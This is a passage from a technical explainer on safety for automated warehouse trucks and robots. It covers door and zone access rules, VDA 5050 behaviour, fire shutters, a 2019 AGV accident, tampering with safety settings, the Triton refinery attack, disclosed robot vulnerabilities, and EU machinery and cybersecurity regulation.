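The expiry time is when the first piece of evidence becomes too old. The zone grant lasts 30 seconds, but a ranging measurement may be valid for only half a second, so the controller must keep measuring until the truck sets off. Door reports also need an age limit. At the library, each door reports its state every two seconds. If a shutter began to close just after a report, a truck moving at 0.8 metres per second could travel 1.6 metres before the next one. On an industrial site, the door's controller should therefore read the switch directly and send the truck a local signal that stops as soon as the shutter moves.

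Requiring all five checks to pass makes wrong entries rarer but causes more needless refusals. If each check independently fails 1 per cent of the time when it should succeed, the system will refuse about 5 per cent of legitimate crossings. A door with 200 legitimate crossings a day would then have about ten needless refusals, and staff would soon look for a way around the system. If each check failed only 0.1 per cent of the time, there would be about one needless refusal a day.

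A second rule applies throughout the passage:

may move = (may enter, or already inside and leaving) ∧ no stop

A robot needs permission to enter, but permission alone is never enough for it to move. Protective stops and emergency stops have the highest priority, followed by the door's own protection, such as an edge sensor that halts the shutter when it touches something. The edge sensor is needed because a scanner near the floor cannot detect a shutter descending onto the load. After these come the confirmed state of the door, the fleet manager's permission and the task controller's plan, in that order. Each level can forbid a movement that a lower level has approved, but it cannot cancel a stop from a higher level.

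Under VDA 5050, trucks report to the fleet manager whether an emergency stop is active and whether anything is in the protective field. These reports help the fleet manager reroute other trucks, but the stop does not depend on them because the truck's own hardware has already carried it out.

A protective stop also leaves the job active, so the forklift in the bottling plant accident could resume its task. A truck that has stopped outside the doorway should check all the conditions again before it enters, since its permission may have expired while it waited.

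The rule is only useful if its conditions come from different sources. Nayantra, a project listed on the Open Robotics forum, combines a language model with Open-RMF so that people can control fleets in ordinary language. If such a model misread an instruction and requested the wrong door, the job check could catch the error, provided the job came from the warehouse's order system. If the model had also created the job, the job would match the wrong door and the check would pass.

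### When something goes wrong in the doorway

A truck that loses its network connection keeps its order and drives on to the last released point. If that point is under the shutter, the truck will stop there. The fleet manager should therefore release the whole route through the zone at once, to a point beyond it.

The zone's settings can defeat this precaution. The site can choose whether a truck already inside the zone stops, continues or evacuates when its grant expires. The default is to stop. Suppose a person in the way delays the truck by 20 seconds while the network is down. The crossing now takes 33 seconds and no extension can reach the truck, so the default setting stops it near the end of the zone, perhaps with its rear still close to the shutter. "Continue" is usually the better setting for a doorway, because the truck can then leave the zone with its scanner still active.

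**The fleet manager withdraws permission.** The withdrawal may take seconds to arrive, so VDA requires the fleet manager to treat the zone as occupied until the truck confirms the withdrawal. With the "continue" setting, the truck finishes its passage and the withdrawal only prevents further entries. If the order is cancelled instead, a truck that plans its own path must stop as soon as possible, even in the doorway. Someone who wants to stop the truck because a person is in danger should use an emergency stop, which does not depend on the fleet manager.

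**The position is out of date.** VDA 5050 requires a truck to report its state at least every 30 seconds and when certain events occur, such as passing a point on its route. If no event occurs, a truck moving at 0.8 metres per second could travel 24 metres between reports. An optional channel carries more frequent position updates. Each message has a time stamp, but if the truck's clock is two seconds fast, a position 2.5 seconds old will appear only half a second old.

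The report also includes whether the truck has localised itself, but a truck that has matched its scan to the wrong aisle would still report that it is localised. VDA reserves the truck's estimate of its position error for logging and display only, so the fleet manager has no protection level for deciding whether a position is good enough. The door in the example therefore relies on its own ranging and floor sensor.

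An outdated record can also make an occupied doorway appear free. When a worker takes manual control of a truck, which VDA calls "intervened" mode, the truck deletes its zone requests even if it is still inside the zone. A fleet manager that treated a missing request as proof of an empty zone could send a second truck into the first. The sensor in step 8 prevents this. Lifts need a similar check. In the discussion *Preventing rotation in lift and use docking to enter and exit*, a user explains that Open-RMF sends the lift to its destination only if the robot's current position is inside the lift. Otherwise, Open-RMF releases the lift, moves the robot back and requests the lift again.

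When a person is in a reserved zone, the truck's scanner has to detect them and stop the truck. The reservation keeps out other trucks but not people, who don't send requests to the fleet manager. A tag such as Amazon's vest would add only its wearer to the fleet manager's record. If the person stays for a minute, the fleet manager can extend the reservation, but the truck still can't move until its protective field is clear.

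### A fire alarm with a truck under the shutter

A fire shutter has to close to hold back fire and smoke, but a truck under it may have stopped to protect someone, so the two safety requirements conflict.

Ideally, the truck drives out before the shutter reaches it. A shutter descending from 3 metres at 0.2 metres per second reaches the top of the 2-metre load after five seconds. A truck that has stopped with only its front under the shutter needs about 4.6 seconds to accelerate and drive its own length forward, which leaves less than half a second for the alarm signal to reach it. The site may therefore need a short delay before the shutter starts to close, which its fire safety engineer would have to approve.

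Fleet software can help clear evacuation routes. Gerkey, who works on Open-RMF, told Robotics 247 in *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs* that robots should go to the sides of hallways when an alarm sounds. The library project planned to test a robot parking in designated safe spots, and MiR's *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* advertises a partner's add-on that makes a fleet leave predefined zones. But such software can have faults. According to ROS, a 2023 release corrected the emergency response of waiting robots, and a 2024 release corrected a conflict between that response and a robot's finishing task. A fire alarm also brings people into the aisles just as the trucks start moving, so the trucks must keep their personnel detection active.

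If a person is standing in front of a truck that is under the shutter, or someone has pressed the truck's emergency stop, the truck must not move. The shutter then comes down on the load, or its edge sensor stops it just above the load, and the opening stays partly unprotected. No order of precedence solves this once it happens, so the site has to make it rare by letting a truck enter only when its exit is free and by keeping people from gathering just beyond the door. Staff also need a way to release a stranded truck's brakes and tow it out.

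The library's lift is simpler to handle because its alarm connection bypasses the fleet software. When the alarm sounds, the lift leaves robot mode, goes to the first floor and keeps its doors open. Its controller then ignores all robot requests until someone restarts it. The library's list of door faults does not cover fire alarms. According to the list, a door that loses its connection ignores all requests until it reconnects, and an open door stays open until it receives another command. A fire door that worked this way could stay open in a fire if the network had failed, which is another reason to wire the alarm directly to the door.

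### The pallet accident of May 2019

On 24 May 2019, an American worker was putting labels on pallets beside an automated guided vehicle made by Messersi. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where the worker stood, but someone had changed the software to mark that area as "free". The vehicle brought a pallet of sorted tile into the area and put it down, pinning the worker between two pallets of tile. A coworker tried to press the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, "but it failed". The worker went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip.

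This account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, whose only source is an OSHA document. The wording is unclear about whether the button was defective or the coworker could not press it properly. The account also omits who changed the software and why, and whether the vehicle had sensors that should have detected the worker. If it did, the vehicle may have muted them to put down the pallet, but the record has no mention of this.

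The area was excluded in software, and one edit removed the exclusion. The fire door's access rule would not have prevented the accident, because the vehicle was presumably the right one, in the right place with a valid job, and the record listed the area as free. All of these conditions depended on the same data, so the mistake made an unsafe movement look authorised.

The only physical safeguard in the account is the emergency stop, and even if the button had worked, it might not have stopped the vehicle in time. If the vehicle was moving at 0.3 metres per second, the coworker took one second to react, and the braking matched the earlier examples, the vehicle would have travelled about 41 centimetres before stopping. That is most of the half-metre an adult needs to stand safely between two pallets. Pressing the button could have limited how hard the pallet pushed, but it would not have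 freed the worker.

Several simple measures could have protected the worker without relying on the map. A steel rail between the labelling area and the pallet spaces would have kept the vehicle out. A sensor could have stopped the vehicle from lowering the pallet unless the floor was clear. The site could also have moved the labelling somewhere the vehicle could not reach. Any of these would still have worked after the software change, unless whoever made it had also removed the rail or disabled the sensor.

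### When a keep-out area must be a safety function

A keep-out area drawn on a map is usually traffic control, meant to keep trucks away from wet floors, parked machines or busy corners. Fleet managers change these areas routinely, and VDA lists "freeing certain areas" among their normal tasks. In a mixed fleet, an area may not apply to every truck in the same way, because some trucks cannot process zones and depend on the fleet manager to route them around it.

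The truck also enforces the boundary with its own localisation, which normally has no safety rating. A truck that enters a blocked zone at 1.6 metres per second and reacts immediately still stops 1.60 metres inside. A 26-centimetre position error could increase this to 1.86 metres. If the truck has matched its scan to the wrong aisle, it may not stop at all.

Mistaken edits add to these errors. If staff change the map 50 times a year, and one change in 1,000 wrongly frees an area where people work, that mistake will happen on average once every 20 years. This rate, about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, would correspond to performance level b. To match level d, staff could make no more than about one such mistake in 5,700 changes. The comparison is rough, since performance levels mainly describe failing parts, but it suggests that even careful editing would not be reliable enough by itself.

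How reliable a keep-out area must be depends on what would happen if it disappeared from the map. If a truck could then drive in but its scanner would still stop it before it reached anyone, the area is traffic control. If losing the area would immediately put someone at greater risk, keeping trucks out is a safety function and has to meet the performance level from the risk assessment. Examples are a spot beside a workstation where trucks put down loads with their sensors muted, an aisle where a technician is on a ladder above the scanner's plane, and the open edge of a dock with people working below.

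A site can meet this requirement with a barrier that the truck cannot pass or a fixed light barrier that triggers a protective stop when a truck crosses it. If the truck has to enforce the boundary itself, it needs a safety-rated position, for example from a coded strip on the floor. The area can also stay on the map so that trucks plan routes around it and seldom reach the barrier. Physical protection makes the layout harder to change, so a site that often rearranges its floor may prefer to move the people.

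## Protecting safety functions from tampering

A site can use its records to estimate how often staff will edit a zone map by mistake, but not how often someone will change it on purpose. An attacker chooses when to act, repeats whatever works and may be able to change every truck in the fleet in one afternoon. According to the December 2025 draft of EN 50742, a European standard on protecting machines against such changes, nobody can predict how likely someone is to exploit a weakness, and designers can assess only what the attack would do to the safety functions.

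### Why failure rates do not cover tampering

A robot arm's safety functions can meet the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 by failing dangerously less than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*. At that rate, 200 arms each running 6,000 hours a year would have about one such failure every two years, almost always on a single arm. If someone sends a wrong settings file from a shared server to all 200, they all lose the safety function at once, but the calculated failure rate stays the same because no part has failed.

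Redundancy does not protect much against tampering either. Two channels protect against a broken part because they rarely fail together, but both usually run the same program with the same settings. If someone has altered these, both channels produce the same wrong result, and comparing them reveals no fault.

The checksums in safety messages detect nearly all random errors, but their formula is public, so an attacker can calculate the correct checksum for a false message. To detect a forgery, the receiver needs a code that only someone with a secret key can produce.

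The table lists the main targets. The speeds assume the truck from the earlier examples, with a 1.60-metre protective field and a stationary person in its path.

| Target | Example of a change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Protective field | Shortened to 1.20 m | The truck hits the person at 0.9 m/s |
| Speed limit | Raised from 1.6 to 2.0 m/s with the same field | The truck hits the person at 1.3 m/s |
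| Zone map | A work area marked as free | A truck puts a load down beside a worker, as in the 2019 accident |
| Safety controller's program | A gate switch left out of the logic | The robot keeps moving with the gate open |
| Scanner's firmware (built-in software) | The output always signals a clear field | The truck never makes a protective stop |
| Stop messages | Forged messages that permit movement | A wall button no longer stops the truck |

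False position signals can also make a truck select the wrong field, even if its software is unchanged. A shift leader who shortens a field to avoid needless stops creates the same danger, and this probably happens far more often than an attack.

The draft of EN 50742 also says that weaknesses cannot create new hazards. This is true of a truck running into someone, which any risk assessment already includes. But a designer may have accepted another hazard because it requires three unlikely faults at once, and an attacker can cause all three. Designers therefore have to reassess the combinations of faults they dismissed as unlikely.

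### The 2017 attack on a refinery

In 2017, attackers took control of safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical complex, which Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* identifies as Petro Rabigh. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* calls their malware, Triton, the first to deliberately target systems that prevent life-threatening accidents. The Schneider Electric Triconex controllers monitored burners and sulphur recovery. A malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

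Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* quotes the FBI as saying that the attackers got into the company's computer network, moved to the network that runs the plant, and then reached the safety system and installed Triton. The FBI dates the use of Triton to June and August, and attributes it to a research institute that the Russian government controls. Augusta Free Press' *Four Russian government employees charged in two infrastructure hacking campaigns* reports that, according to US prosecutors, the attackers designed the malware to make the safety system work unsafely while appearing normal, but it instead caused a fault that triggered two emergency shutdowns.

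The safety controllers shut the plant down because bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several of them detected. They responded to the fault as intended, but this protected the plant only because the attackers had made mistakes. Better malware might have stayed in place until the plant needed its safety system. The plant also missed the warning from the first shutdown and called in investigators only after the second, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack*.

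Schneider Electric issued a patch, according to *TTPs of Indicted State Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeting the Energy Sector* (2022) by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Wypior explains in *TRITON's Tactics and Techniques in the ICS domain* that Triton could reprogram a Triconex controller whose switch was set to "Program" mode. Staff need that mode only while they are changing the program.

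Few warehouses would attract attackers with a government's resources, and Triton worked only on one controller model with particular firmware. But a robot fleet may have hundreds of identical controllers on one radio network, so an attack that works on one truck will probably work on the rest.

### Weaknesses found in robots

In May 2026, CISA and the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots disclosed a critical flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs the company's robot arms. Anyone who could reach one of its network services could take over the robot's controller without logging in, according to SecurityWeek. The attack was possible only if the site had switched that service on. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and version 5.25.1 fixes it. Company firewalls normally block access from the internet, but an attacker already on the site's network could still reach the robot, as TechRadar's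 *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* explains. CISA had received no reports of attacks using the flaw.

A month later, CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) described a weakness in the software for Yarbo's mobile robots, which do yard work such as mowing and clearing snow. An attacker could obtain login details built into the software, read the robots' data and potentially send commands to the whole fleet. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26–600)* (2026) lists app versions before 3.17.4 and every version of the cloud messaging service as affected, and advises users to update. Owners can update the app, but only the company can update the cloud service.

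Researchers had found weaknesses in logistics robots before. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10273* (2020) concerns the MiR100, a mobile robot that carries goods indoors. Firmware up to version 2.8.1.1 left the files on its controller unprotected, so an attacker on the robot's network could use other flaws to copy them. The stolen files can help someone plan an attack that moves the robot. Another alert, CISA's *Robot Motion Servers*, covers programs that run on a robot's controller and receive target positions over a network. A flaw in these programs could let an attacker run their own code on the controller.

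The danger of such a flaw depends on what the compromised software can change. If it can only send movement commands, a separate safety layer should still stop the robot when a person is in its way, though the robot could still drop a load, block an exit or drive to the wrong place. If the software can also write to the safety settings, the attacker can disable that protection before moving the robot. The task controller should therefore have at most read access to those settings, and so should an AI model that might change them by mistake.

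### Keeping the approved settings in place

The refinery attackers reached the safety controllers by moving from one network to another. A site can make this harder by putting its safety controllers on a separate network and letting only status reports pass to the fleet manager. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) likewise recommends minimising the network exposure of control systems. Separation does not stop malware that arrives on a technician's laptop or a memory stick. It is also inconvenient in a large fleet, because changing one number on 200 trucks means walking to each truck.

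Signed configurations make central updates safer. When an engineer approves a settings file, software uses a private key to calculate a signature from the file's contents. Each truck's safety controller checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the file if it has changed since it was signed. Secure boot uses a similar check to ensure that the machine's own software starts only if the manufacturer has signed it. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* lists secure boot among the measures in EN 50742, along with switching off unused network services. A signature identifies who approved a file, but not whether the protective field set in it is long enough, and anyone who steals the private key can sign a dangerous file.

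Many safety controllers can also display a checksum of their settings at start-up. A technician compares it with the one recorded at the last safety test, and the two will differ if someone has shortened a protective field. This takes seconds and works well against unrecorded edits by staff. A skilled attacker can adjust unused parts of a file until it produces the old 32-bit checksum, but doing this with a modern 256-bit cryptographic code is practically impossible. Altered firmware could display the expected number, so the check is more reliable when a separate device reads the settings.

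A key switch requires someone to be at the machine. According to ANSI, ISO 10218-1 calls for a mode selector that staff can lock in each position, for example with a removable key, but a manufacturer may use access codes instead. A key is better for changing safety settings because an attacker may be able to steal a code and enter it remotely. The switch must physically block changes to the program, because altered software could ignore a switch position that it only reads. Staff also have to remove the key afterwards.

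One person should enter each new setting, and another should check it before it takes effect. In the earlier example of map editing, staff made one dangerous mistake in 1,000 changes, but level d allowed no more than one in 5,700. If the second person catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, one in 10,000 changes gets through, which meets the limit, but if they catch only 80 per cent, one in 5,000 gets through, which is too many. The check gives no protection if the second person approves everything without looking, or if both people agree to bypass a sensor.

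A log of who changed what and when should go to a separate computer so that an attacker who gains access to the truck cannot erase it. Staff cannot examine hundreds of ordinary protective stops a day, but they can investigate every unexplained fault in a safety controller, every changed checksum and every program mode that nobody requested, because these events are rare.

After a change, a technician has to retest the affected function. If measuring the stopping distance takes 20 minutes per truck, retesting a fleet of 200 takes about 67 hours. A site can reasonably do the full test on one truck of each type, confirm that the others have identical settings, and check their brakes at the usual intervals. The site has to read the settings from each truck, because the update server's record may be wrong.

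### When security gets in the way of safety

Computer systems often lock an account after several wrong passwords. Suppose a truck has pinned a worker against a rack, and a technician needs to log in to move the truck. If the technician, under stress, mistypes the password three times, the system locks the account for 15 minutes. An attacker could also lock out every technician by entering wrong passwords.

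Designers can avoid this by never requiring a login to stop a machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires the emergency stop to work at all times and in every mode. Freeing a trapped person should not require a password either. A mechanical brake release lets staff push the truck away if they know where the release is and the truck is on level ground. Account locks can then apply only to settings changes, where a 15-minute delay rarely hurts anyone.

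According to IBF Solutions, a machine must go to a safe state when it detects an irregularity in its safety control data. Stopping is sensible for a truck, but this response lets an attacker stop a whole fleet by sending corrupted messages. A walking robot would have to sit or kneel before its power goes off so that it doesn't fall.

The hardest choice is whether to install a security patch before repeating the tests on a safety function. A team may publish a patch within days of finding a flaw, but the tests can take weeks, and the flaw stays open if the site waits for them. If the site installs the patch first and it lengthens a truck's response time from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, the truck would need another 32 centimetres to stop for a person walking towards it, and the tested field would be too short.

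A separate safety layer makes the choice easier, because staff can patch the task controller immediately without touching the tested safety functions. If the flaw is in the safety controller, the site can disconnect it from outside networks or take the trucks out of service until the manufacturer has tested the patch. According to IBF Solutions, EN 50742 requires that updates not compromise functional safety during or after installation.

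Under EU law, a software change can also count as a "substantial modification" of a machine. This applies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change, and the change creates a hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for certain new protective measures. A manufacturer's planned patch will rarely meet this definition, but a site that rewrites its own safety program has more reason to check whether its change does.

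### Standards and the Machinery Regulation

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as they affect the robot's safety, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025). Part 1 also has clauses on communications and on setting the parameters of safety functions, and it requires cybersecurity information in the robot's handbook. An expert writing in ELE Times says the standard now makes a cybersecurity risk assessment compulsory. The standard refers to IEC TS 63074, a specification on security in machine safety, for the method, and that specification relies on the IEC 62443 series. The expert would have preferred more emphasis on IEC 62443 itself but considers the result good.

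Engineers usually secure industrial control systems by following the IEC 62443 series of standards. They group equipment with similar security needs, control the connections between the groups, and assign each group a security level based on the attackers it has to resist. The levels range from protection against accidental or casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with large resources. Separate parts of the series set requirements for how manufacturers develop products, for whole systems and for individual components. A security level describes how much effort an attack should take, so engineers cannot convert it into failures per hour or add it to a performance level.

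The Machinery Regulation makes protection against tampering a legal duty. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and collect evidence of any intervention in that software. A log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must cover five years after each upload. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", though what counts as foreseeable is open to argument.

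The regulation prohibits changes to settings that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes a machine makes while learning. For example, if no one has walked into a truck's protective field, the truck still may not learn to use a shorter one. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must keep to its defined task and space. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for one year.

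Safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning are also in the regulation's strictest category, so an independent body must assess them. Ordinary devices that detect people are in a less strict category, and manufacturers can assess these themselves if they fully apply the recognised standards. As with the draft truck standard, it is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before delivery, so manufacturers should settle this with an assessment body early.

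The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, begin, so that manufacturers would not have to adapt twice. According to IBF Solutions, the request covers the section on corruption and the five-year log. The argument about duplicate work is reasonable, but the delay would also have let manufacturers sell machines without this protection for almost 11 more months. The Northern Ireland Assembly still gave the January date after the EU amended the regulation in the summer, and *Webinar*, an event page by the Swedish research institute RISE, lists cybersecurity among the requirements that start then.

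The summer amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, makes the Machinery Regulation, not the EU's AI Act, the main source of technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of a vision system that detects people. The Commission must write the technical requirements into the regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026). Until machinery has its own recognised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those recognised under the AI Act. The amendment avoids two separate assessments of the same detector, but its manufacturer does not yet know the final requirements.

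EN 50742 should eventually give manufacturers a recognised way to meet the rules on corruption, using either its own method or IEC 62443. Its own method compares an attacker's abilities with the effort an attack would take and assigns each safety function a level from 0 to 3. The level is a judgement of how exposed the machine is, which is consistent with the draft's position that nobody can predict an attack. According to IBF Solutions, the standard was in its final vote on 5 October 2026, which left little time before January. The 2025 draft does not cover machines already installed, the user's duties or external systems. A fleet manager on a separate server probably counts as an external system, so a site would have to protect it under other rules.

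Part of the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU must now give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product. A full notification is due within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. In 2025, work was under way to adopt that year's edition of ISO 10218 as a new version of the voluntary US standard R15.06, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. CISA's robot advisories are also only recommendations, so a US warehouse can legally leave a known flaw unpatched unless another duty applies, such as the employer's general duty to keep the workplace safe.
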